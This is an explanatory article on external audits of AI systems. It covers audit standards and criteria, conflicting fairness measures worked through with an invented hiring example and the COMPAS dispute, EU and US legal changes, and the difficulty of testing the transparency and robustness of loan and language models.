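# External auditing of AI systems: criteria, outside expertise and long-term records

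## What is an external audit of an AI system?

An external audit of an AI system is a check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, by someone independent of both its maker and its user. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The system may be ordinary decision software, such as a program that ranks job applicants or scores loan applications, or one of the most capable general models, which answer questions, write code and carry out tasks for very large numbers of people. The people who depend on the system usually cannot inspect it themselves, and an audit gives them some grounds for believing or doubting its maker's claims.

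Lawmakers have started to require external audits of AI systems before auditors have agreed on how to do them. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires an independent "bias audit" of automated tools for hiring and promotion. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam and colleagues, who have performed audits under that law, found little or no agreement on practices, procedures or standards for such audits. Their proposed framework borrows from financial auditing, which is much older and the easiest place for a newcomer to start.

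### The parts of an audit

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is a general standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for professional accountants who check things other than financial accounts. It predates the present interest in AI and covers subjects as different as sustainability reports and compliance with a law, so it describes an audit in very general terms.

An audit of a model that a bank uses to decide on loan applications has at least three parties: the auditee (the bank, which is responsible for the model), the auditor, and the intended readers, perhaps a regulator or a consumer group. It also has a subject matter, such as the model's treatment of different groups of applicants, and criteria, which are the benchmarks for measuring that treatment. Applying the criteria to the subject matter produces a result, such as a table of approval rates by group.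 The auditor then needs enough evidence, of good enough quality, that the result is right. The audit must end in a signed, written conclusion. An accountant who carries out a list of agreed tests and reports only the findings has therefore not done an audit in this sense, and neither has a consultant who advises the bank on improvements.

Either side can do the measuring. The bank may compute the approval rates and have the auditor check them, which Lam and colleagues call indirect verification, or the auditor may test the model directly, which they call direct assessment. They think direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification is more efficient for large companies that already have internal audit teams. In their procedure, the auditor first uses questionnaires or interviews to learn how the system works. The auditee then submits documents for each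 criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion. Next, the auditor tests whether the documents are true, for example by watching the auditee's staff repeat a calculation. The procedure ends with a public report, followed by a certificate that records a pass or a fail.

Lam and colleagues call this kind of audit a "criterion audit". They require that the criteria be standardised and public, that the audit aim to measure compliance with a law or similar framework, that the auditors have standard training and accreditation, and that at least part of the result be public. The publication requirements are stricter than those in accounting practice. The IAASB requires only that the intended readers can see the criteria, and it allows the report to go to those readers alone.

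### Suitable criteria

An auditor who follows the IAASB's standard must use criteria that have five properties, so the auditor can't accept just any benchmark the client offers. The table lists the properties and gives, for each one, an invented example of a criterion for the bank's model that lacks it.

| Property | What the criteria must do | How a criterion for a loan model could fail |
|---|---|---|
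| Relevance | Produce a result that helps the readers make decisions | It measures processing speed, when the readers are worried about discrimination |
| Completeness | Omit no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | It covers approvals and ignores the interest rates that borrowers pay |
| Reliability | Let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | It asks for "no undue bias" and stops there |
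| Neutrality | Produce a result free from bias | The bank chose it after seeing which measure its model would pass |
| Understandability | Produce a result that the readers can understand | It yields a statistic that only its inventor can interpret |

The American counterpart, *AT Section 101* from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, lists four attributes of suitable criteria: objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. Objectivity corresponds to neutrality and measurability to reliability, while understandability is not listed separately. The PCAOB considers a criterion measurable if competent people using it would ordinarily obtain materially similar measurements. If they would not, the auditor should not take the job. The IAASB also says that vague descriptions of expectations do not count as criteria. An auditor who discovers only after starting that the criteria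 are unsuitable must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must qualify the conclusion, make it adverse or decline to give one.

A subject can have more than one suitable set of criteria. Both bodies use the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the complaints it resolves and another by repeat purchases within three months. The reader therefore needs to know which measure the auditor used.

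### Fair accounts and fair loan models

Auditing a company's accounts differs from auditing its AI because financial auditors have a large body of accounting rules to work from. These rules let an auditor report that the accounts are "fairly" stated. They settle when a sale counts as revenue, how to value a loan that may go bad, and what the company must disclose. Auditors still have to use judgement. The PCAOB accepts that forecasts allow a wider range of reasonable answers than hard data and that auditors will not always agree, but their disagreements are about how to apply the same rules.

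Suppose a bank asks an auditor to confirm that its loan model is fair. The model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. One auditor divides the second figure by the first, gets 0.75, and reports that the model is unfair to the second group. A second auditor looks at the people who received loans, finds that 5% of them default in each group, and reports that the bank holds everyone to the same standard of risk. Both calculations are correct, but they use different measures of fairness. Many such measures exist, and the bank's request does not specify which one to use.

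ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, advises auditors to ask whether a rule would allow two materially different versions of the same thing to count as properly prepared. If so, the rule is probably too vague to audit against, and management has to write down a more exact basis first. By this test, the claim "This loan model is fair" is clearly too vague.

The bank could replace the claim with a narrower one that an auditor can check, for example that in the past year no group's approval rate fell below 80% of the highest group's rate. The IAASB allows an audit of one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect alone, though the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. But the narrower claim is incomplete, because it leaves out interest rates, wrongly refused applicants and other things readers might mean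 by fairness. Criteria written for a particular audit are also unsuitable if the result would mislead readers, and a bank that advertised this result as proof of a fair model would come close to misleading them. So broad claims tend to fail on reliability, and narrowing them tends to make them fail on completeness. Accounting rules greatly reduced this problem by becoming both detailed and wide in scope, but no comparable body of rules exists yet for AI.

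Legislation can supply some of the missing criteria, because auditors may normally presume that criteria in a law are suitable. New York's law requires an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. But Lam and colleagues had to write fourteen criteria to make the law auditable. Eight concern the calculation, and even these leave the company with choices to defend, such as whether "selected" means invited to interview or hired. The other six cover whether someone in the company is accountable for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks, which the law does not spell out. There are good reasons to add these six, but another auditor could read the same law, leave them all out and pass a company that Lam and colleagues would fail. Suitable criteria are supposed to prevent this inconsistency.

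### How much confidence an audit gives

Auditors offer two levels of assurance, which differ partly in how the auditor words the conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor gives an opinion, for example that a bank's figures follow the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest that the figures do not follow the criteria. US accountants call the first an examination and the second a review, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*.

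The amount of work also differs. For a limited engagement, the auditor may examine fewer items and rely more on questions to staff and on checks of whether the numbers look plausible. For reasonable assurance on the bank's approval rates, the auditor would also have to examine how the bank controls the preparation of those figures, and test whether the controls work if the conclusion depends on them. The IAASB describes the aim as reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion. That risk depends on how likely an error is in the first place, how likely the bank's own checks are to miss it, and how likely the auditor's tests are to miss it too. The auditor controls only the last of these. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors do not ordinarily express the level of assurance as a percentage.

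Under both the international and the American standard, criteria that are too vague for a full examination are also too vague for a lighter review. A company that cannot get an opinion on whether its model is "fair" because the criterion is too vague therefore cannot get a weaker opinion on that question either. The American rules are under revision, with a proposed start in June 2029 according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*, but the revision keeps both levels.

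### Exercises that resemble an audit

People use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "impact assessment" almost interchangeably, a practice Bogen (2025) criticises in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group. Bogen classifies these exercises by their breadth and by the independence of the people who carry them out. From broadest to narrowest, they are exploratory (looking for any harm at all), structured (checking for a fixed list of harms), focused (examining a single harm) and specific (comparing a system with a defined metric or requirement). Independence ranges from self-assessment, through verification by a reasonably disinterested outsider, to investigation by outsiders who choose their own questions and publish what they like.

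In this scheme, an audit is near the specific end. An audit that the auditee commissions usually has only the middle degree of independence, because the two sides agree on the scope beforehand. Fixed criteria make an audit's answer definite but also limit it, because the audit can easily miss a harm that nobody thought to write down. Bogen warns against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry.

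An evaluation measures how a system behaves, often as a score on a set of test questions. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor uses the score as evidence and compares it with a threshold fixed in advance. Red-teaming means attacking a system to draw out harmful outputs or weaknesses, and Bogen points out that it serves two different aims. Discovering unforeseen harms requires a broad mix of testers with few restrictions, while testing a particular safeguard may require specialists and a strict protocol. A red team that finds no problem can show that a system meets a standard only if someone defined that standard first. This matters especially for the most capable general models, because outsiders often scrutinize them through evaluations and red-teaming.

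An impact assessment is a study of how a system might affect people. Companies usually do it themselves, and the result is typically a ranked list of risks, with no pass or fail. A certificate records that a system or an organisation met some standard, and it is only as reliable as the inquiry behind it. Conformity assessment is a legal procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets the law's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The EU's AI Act requires one for high-risk systems. It has most of the features of an external audit when it is done by a notified body, which is an officially designated outside organisation, but it is a self-assessment where the law lets the provider do it alone.

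Investigations by journalists and campaigners are harder to classify. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts as an audit the
 study by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. Lam and colleagues would exclude such work because the investigators have no formal access to the system. Access seems the wrong test, because an outsider who states the criteria, gathers evidence and reports a conclusion has done what an auditor does, though often with weaker evidence.

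### Model, system and organisation

A company that says "We had our AI audited" could mean an audit of at least three things: the model, the system in its setting, or the organisation's processes. For the bank, the model is the software that turns an application into a score. The system in its setting includes the cut-off score, the data that feed the model, the staff who can overrule it and the customers who apply. The organisation's processes are how the bank tests the model, handles complaints and assigns responsibility.

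A good result for one is weak evidence about the others. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that shows candidates in pages, so that those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. An audit that tested only the ranking model could miss this, because the harm comes from the screen layout and recruiters' habits. Similarly, a company may have a committee, a policy and complete minutes, and still run a model that performs badly. ACCA, an accountants' professional body, drew a similar division in a 2025 paper with EY, a firm that sells such services. Governance assessments examine the organisation, performance assessments measure accuracy, non-discrimination and reliability, and conformity assessments check whether the system complies with a law or standard.

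The gap is even wider for a general model, because the provider's model may be used in a tutoring service, a hospital and a call centre. An auditor who has tested the model for the provider cannot vouch for what each deployer has built around it.

### Three practical problems

The first problem, already seen in the loan model, is that fairness has no agreed criteria. Much the same is true of transparency and robustness, the other two qualities people most often want an auditor to confirm.

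The second is expertise. The IAASB expects the person who signs the report to have long training in assurance and enough knowledge of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. An auditor may bring in a specialist, but the PCAOB's rules require the auditor to know enough to explain the task and judge whether the specialist has done it. An accountant who cannot tell whether a test sample resembles the bank's real applicants would struggle to make that judgment. A machine-learning researcher can assess the sample but may never have learned how to weigh evidence from a client with an interest in the result. Lam and colleagues report that people who audit algorithms still learn mostly on the job. An auditor must also be independent, which is difficult when the auditee pays for the audit.

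An external audit also depends on records. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against set standards throughout its life. They distinguish it from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A model that nobody can fully explain may still be auditable if its owner has kept the documentation, the history of its data and the logs of what it did. Verma and colleagues find that developers often regard this paperwork as optional and time-consuming. The IAASB lists a company's document retention policy as one reason that evidence that should exist may be missing. If the bank replaced its model twice in six years and kept only the latest version, an auditor cannot rerun the version that refused an applicant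 in the first year.

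## Why is there no agreed test of fairness?

Many tests of fairness exist, and a single system can pass some and fail others without anyone having made a mistake. This happened to the two auditors of the bank's loan model. Choosing between their tests requires deciding which kind of equality matters for loans, which is not a mathematical decision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Mathematics can be used to prove when the tests must conflict, and in those cases nobody can avoid the choice by building a better system.

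### The measures

Suppose an employer uses a program to screen job applicants, and it later becomes clear which applicants could do the job well. Call these applicants qualified. The program makes a false positive when it selects an unqualified applicant, and a false negative when it rejects a qualified one. For each group of applicants, an auditor can then calculate:

- **Base rate (p):** the share of applicants who are qualified.
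- **Selection rate:** the share of applicants whom the program selects.
- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of unqualified applicants whom the program selects.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of qualified applicants whom the program rejects.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

Dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio that New York's law requires.

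Most fairness criteria require one or more of these numbers to be equal across groups. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates. Predictive parity requires equal PPVs, so that selected people are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. Error rate balance requires both equal FPRs and equal FNRs. Calibration applies to programs that produce a score instead of a yes or no, and requires people with the same score to be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group.

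The four-fifths rule is a looser version of statistical parity. It comes from hiring guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", the legal term for a practice that falls more heavily on one group. This threshold is a rule of thumb. In a small group, one or two hires can move the ratio across it by chance.

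### One program, four verdicts

The following invented example has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. Half of group A is qualified and a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 760 |
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
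| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The program passes a test of equal PPV, because in both groups four in five of the people it selects are qualified. It also passes a test of equal FNR. It fails a test of equal FPR, because an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from the other group. It also fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, with an impact ratio of 0.20/0.50 = 0.4.

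How much each failure matters depends on the use. Selection is the favourable outcome here, so the error that hurts applicants is the false negative, which is equally common in both groups. The gap in false positive rates means only that unqualified people in group B are selected less often than those in the other group. When a program predicts crime, a positive result leads to harsher treatment, so the false positive is the error that hurts people.

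### Why the measures conflict

These numbers are not a quirk of the example. In a group of N people, the program correctly selects p × (1 − FNR) × N of them. For each correct selection it also makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

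FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ. The selection rate is p × (1 − FNR)/PPV, so when PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, here 0.2/0.5.

To pass the four-fifths rule without changing group A's results, the employer must select at least 400 people from group B. Only 200 applicants in that group are qualified, so at least half of those selected will be unqualified. If the employer instead leaves group B's results alone, it can select at most 250 people from group A and must reject at least half of that group's qualified applicants. Equalizing the FPRs is also difficult. To lower group A's FPR to 0.05 while keeping its PPV at 0.8, the program would have to reject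 400 of the group's 500 qualified applicants.

The public dispute over COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, followed this pattern. ProPublica found that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. At cut-offs of 4 or more on the ten-point scale, COMPAS satisfied predictive parity but had unequal error rates. The difference in error rates was also large at 7, the cut-off preferred by some critics who had argued that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low.

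The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Under the identity, this difference alone would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even if PPVs and FNRs were equal. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people in a group who receive a score of 0.7 turn out to be positive (qualified, in the hiring example). Balance for the positive class means that positive people have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means that negative people do too. All three conditions can hold only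 if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

Suppose that, in both groups, positive people score x on average and negative people score y. If a share p of a group is positive, the group's average score is p × x + (1 − p) × y. Calibration makes this average equal to p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0.

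Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is close to one of the exceptions. When base rates are nearly equal, the conflict may be too small to matter. For example, if group B's base rate were 0.48 and its PPV and FNR stayed the same, its FPR would be about 0.18 against group A's 0.20, and the impact ratio would be 0.96. An auditor who allowed differences of a few percentage points would pass the program on every test.

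Perfect prediction, by contrast, does not help with the four-fifths rule. In the original example, a program that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would still have an impact ratio of 0.4. An employer who thinks this is unfair is objecting to the difference in base rates itself, or to how it was measured. Replacing the program with a person does not remove the problem either, because the theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

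### Choices that come before any formula

An auditor has to make several decisions before calculating anything, and each can reverse the verdict.

The auditor must first divide people into groups. Chouldechova's data contained six racial groups, and the analysis kept the two largest, which made up 85% of the people. This is reasonable in a study of method, but an audit that did the same would have no findings on the other 15%. Official categories are also disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, criticises "Asian" and "Hispanic" as arbitrary categories that include both too much and too little. Splitting them further would make comparisons more informative but leave fewer people in each group.

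A program can also appear fair on each trait separately but select people with different combinations of traits at unequal rates. Suppose it selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women in one ethnic group, and 40% of the men and 60% of the women in another. If all four subgroups are the same size, the selection rate is 50% for men, for women and for each ethnic group, so every single-trait comparison gives an impact ratio of 1. But the ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest is 0.67. Real systems can have gaps of this kind. *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025) cites a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

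Base rates and error rates also depend on the label, the recorded outcome that stands for what the auditor wants to measure. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records usually contain arrests. Nandi describes a health program that used patients' predicted costs to stand for how ill they were. Disadvantaged patients had less access to care and so cost less, which meant the program could turn away severely ill people. A test that used the same cost data as its label could easily have missed this. In the hiring example, suppose the employer's measure of job performance wrongly labels 200 of the rejected applicants in group B as unqualified. The true FNR for group B would then be 0.6, but the auditor would calculate 0.2.

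Many applicants have no label, because an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Ordinary business records therefore give the selection rate and the PPV, but not the FPR, the FNR or the base rate, which all depend on what the rejected applicants would have done. The two auditors of the loan model used approval rates and default rates, the two measures that a bank's own files can supply. Estimating the others requires either an experiment, such as lending to some applicants whom the model would refuse, or assumptions that another auditor might reject.

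Finally, the auditor must choose the population to compare. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the workers in other, better jobs were white. A lower court held that this contrast was enough to begin a discrimination case, but the Supreme Court disagreed and required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. An auditor would find a large gap by comparing the two workforces, but might find a small one by comparing applicants for the better jobs with the people hired. In the worked example, the impact ratio is 0.4 among all applicants but 1 among qualified applicants, because the program selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group.

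### Missing data on protected traits

All of these tests require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. Many organisations do not have this information, because they never asked for it or because the law discouraged them from keeping it. Deleting the ethnicity column does not make a model fair, since postcodes, names and schools can carry much of the same information, and it stops the auditor from measuring how results differ between ethnic groups. The auditor can try to infer ethnicity from names and addresses, but errors can hide a real gap or create a false one.

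EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this exception with a new Article 4a, which covers providers and deployers of any AI system or model. A bank that bought its loan model can now rely on the article to test the model for ethnic bias, and so can a public office that uses a lower-risk program to assess permit applications.

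The organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose. It must limit re-use, apply strong security measures such as replacing names with codes, control and document who sees the data, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

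Under another condition, the organisation must not transfer the data to other parties or give them access, which complicates external audits. The article does not define "other parties", but an outside auditor very likely counts as one. The auditor could write the test, have the bank's staff run it and receive only the totals for each group, but would then depend on the bank to run it properly. The deletion rule may also prevent a second auditor from repeating the first one's calculation.

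Article 4a also only permits organisations to use the data, so a bank that has never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has to ask, and they may decline to answer. The European Union expressly imposed no duty to test on the newly covered organisations. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias in their data, but only from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

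The United States is moving in the other direction. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring companies to report the race and sex of their workers. The commission had used these figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Investigators could not calculate selection rates from them, because they cover workers and not applicants, but could use them to identify companies to examine more closely.

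### Can the law simply choose a measure?

A lawyer or a regulator might object that auditing doesn't need a universal test of fairness. A legislature or an industry can pick a suitable measure for one use, and auditors can apply it, much as accountants apply a rule on when to count a sale without first agreeing on what honesty is.

Different uses seem to call for different measures. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending, where few people would want courts to rate equal shares of every group as dangerous regardless of what their members do. Fixing a measure by law also makes audits more reliable, because two competent auditors with the same data and definitions will calculate the same ratio. New York City's hiring-audit law fixes a measure in this way, and the four-fifths rule has given American employers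 a common standard since 1978. According to the National Law Review, the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule define "selection procedure" broadly enough to cover AI screening tools.

The four-fifths rule was never a complete test of fairness, even in the law it was written for. A disparate-impact claim, in which workers challenge a practice for its unequal effects, has three steps. The workers must show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller effect. An impact ratio of 0.4 is relevant only to the first step. The employer in the worked example would answer that its program predicts job performance equally well in both groups, which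 is close to an argument from equal PPV. The law used a selection-rate test to decide which practices needed a justification, and then required a different kind of evidence rather than relying on one measure.

The criteria for that evidence are now in dispute too. The 1978 guidelines list 34 essential items for documenting a study that links a test to job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel considers this far more than the statute requires and would accept any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. An auditor who switched from the guidelines to this reading could pass a program that had previously failed, even though the program and its impact ratio had not changed.

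There is also legal disagreement over whether unequal results are wrong in themselves. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional, because it holds employers liable for unequal effects without regard to their likely intent and so pushes them to make decisions by race. In its view, unequal results are not wrong in themselves, though statistics can still help to prove intentional discrimination. The opinion does not bind the courts, and disparate-impact claims remain in the statute, but federal agencies have acted on it. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC planned to rescind its own part of the guidelines from January 2027 and had sent the proposal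 to the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026) in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* still advise employers to keep testing for adverse impact.

The reply therefore succeeds for narrow claims. A legislature can choose a measure for hiring, and an auditor can then report reliably whether an employer's figures meet it. But that choice doesn't settle which measure to use for loans or medical care, and it lasts only as long as the political agreement behind it. An industry's own choice is weaker still if companies can still adopt whichever measure suits them.

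### Open-ended language models

The formulas so far apply only to yes-or-no decisions. They work when a language model sorts job applications into two piles, but not when it writes a reference letter, tells a story or answers a medical question. As *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains, one approach is to give each response a numerical score, such as for hostility, and compare the scores between groups. Another is to examine the probabilities the model gives to different outputs. With the first approach, the auditor has to defend the scoring method as well as the fairness measure, and automatic scorers and human raters both have biases.

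The result also depends on the wording of the request. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, showed this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. Their prompts were about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and came in four formats: a description of a job applicant, the continuation of a story, notes on a workplace incident and a personnel memo. They counted how many of the 3,200 responses contained stereotyped keywords. The rate for the worst-affected group was 6.5% in the applicant descriptions, 23% in the stories, 13% in the incident notes and 4% in the memos. Under a rule that flags any group with a rate above 5%, an auditor who used only memos would clear the model, while one who used only stories would flag it for all four groups.

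The results also depended on the random seed. When one set of prompts was run with five different seeds, the worst-group rate varied between 9.4% and 12.5%, so with a threshold of 10% or 12%, some runs would have passed and others failed.

The experiment tested one small model, and a keyword count is a crude way to detect stereotypes. The 5% rule also sets a ceiling for each group without comparing groups. The four groups looked almost the same when averaged over all the prompts. So the experiment is good evidence that an auditor's choice of prompts can decide the verdict, but weaker evidence about how much that choice changes the gap between groups. Some evidence on the gap comes from image generators, where changing "a person" to "one person" in a prompt altered the demographic mix of the people pictured.

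Refusals also complicate tests of fairness, because a model may decline a request about one group and fulfil the same request about another. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research that found such differences by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Many audits discard refusals as missing data. An auditor who does this could record an improvement when the provider has only replaced offensive answers about a group with refusals. Refusals can also come from filters the provider has placed around the model, so a test of the model alone may not match what users experience.

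Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card", a standard form for disclosing the prompts, groups, settings, scoring method and treatment of refusals behind any fairness claim. A second auditor could then repeat the test and see why two results differ. The card would not define fairness or settle which prompts to use, and the researchers accept that a company could still pick prompts that make its model look good.

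Narrowing the claim to one use is again more promising. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the US health company CVS Health that generates responses to prompts from a particular application and helps the user choose measures that fit it. A hospital that uses a language model to draft letters to patients can collect real requests, vary the patient's ethnicity or sex, and compare the letters. The model's provider cannot do this for every use its customers find, and its own fairness scores may poorly predict whether the hospital's letters are fair.

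## Why is there no agreed test of transparency or robustness?

Precise measures exist for only some parts of transparency and robustness. Fairness, by contrast, has many precise measures, but auditors have no agreed way to choose between them. The terms "transparency" and "robustness" also each cover several properties, so a bank can truthfully call its loan model transparent or robust in one sense while the model fails in another.

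### Disclosure, explanation and traceability

Disclosure is information about a system as a whole, such as its purpose, training data and known weaknesses. It mainly serves people deciding whether to buy, use, regulate or study the system. An explanation gives the reasons for one decision. It serves the applicant whom the bank refused, or the employee deciding whether to overrule the model. Traceability means that someone can later reconstruct how a result was produced. Verma and colleagues count it as part of auditability, and auditors and investigators need it most.

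A bank could publish a long description of its model and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model rejected her application. Another bank could give every applicant a clear reason for its decision but keep no copy of the model it used.

Traceability is fairly easy to test. An auditor can pick fifty past decisions at random, ask a bank for the inputs, the model version and the name of the employee who signed off, and rerun the model to see whether the scores match. Auditors may disagree about how far back the records should go, which depends partly on legal duties to keep technical documentation.

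### Scoring disclosure

A checklist works well for disclosure because whether a company has published a particular fact is usually a yes-or-no question. The best-known checklist for general models is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory answer. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers collected the information for the other six.

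Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the figures are hard to compare because in 2025 the team tightened the criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including the two that came last. Some of the decline is real, however. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

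Two people who apply the checklist to the same documents should reach similar scores, so it does well on reliability, which accountants require of criteria. It does less well on relevance, because a company earns as much credit for disclosing its water use as for disclosing whether its model was trained on the questions used to test it. A company also earns the point just by publishing a figure, and an auditor would need the company's internal records to check that the figure is true. The US telecommunications agency NTIA argued in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that disclosure is valuable mainly as an input to accountability, and that audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance.

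Judgements of transparency also depend on who the disclosure is for. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A company that disclosed everything to its regulator but nothing to the public would score badly on the index, although the regulator might have all the information it needed.

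The EU's AI Act also relies partly on a list. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which sets out the Act's transparency duty, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and expected lifetime, among other things. An auditor can check for these items but has no threshold for "sufficiently". The auditor could give loan officers the instructions and twenty sample scores and count how many they interpret correctly, but the article doesn't settle whether 70% would be enough. The article is also written for deployers, so a bank's applicants may receive nothing even if the bank receives full instructions.

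### Why explanations disagree

Many models are too complex for anyone to read the reasons for a decision from the calculation. Companies therefore often use a second program to estimate, after the decision, which inputs mattered most. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation, and SHAP is one of the most widely used methods for producing one.

Suppose the bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 80%, and only two inputs matter: low savings and a large loan. SHAP estimates what the model would predict without one or both of them. Because the model needs a value for every input, SHAP fills the gaps with values from a sample of other people, the "background" data, and averages the predictions. Say the average is 20% with neither input, 40% with savings alone and 50% with loan size alone. Savings then adds 20 points if it is added first (from 20% to 40%) and 30 points if it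 is added second (from 50% to 80%), an average of 25. Loan size adds 30 or 40 points, an average of 35, so SHAP ranks loan size as the main reason.

With another background sample, the two middle figures might be 50% for savings alone and 40% for loan size alone. The averages would swap, and savings would become the main reason for the refusal, even though the model, the applicant and the decision were the same. Real models have more inputs. With 16 inputs, an exact calculation needs 32,768 combinations for each input, so SHAP usually samples the combinations as well, which adds another source of variation.

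In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP's explanations vary between runs on the same case. They ran SHAP five times on each case, with 100 background records per run. In their main example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. One run gives the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons, while another gives savings, checking account status and credit history.

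Such a complete reversal was unusual on that dataset, where the leading reason ranked first in about 96–97% of runs with the same type of model. On a larger lending dataset, however, two runs gave different leading reasons in 42.9% of comparisons, and an improved sampling method lowered this only to 32.0%. Larger background samples can make SHAP more stable, but they require more computation. Even with a sample of 100 records, one run over 9,000 cases took about a day on a specialised processor.

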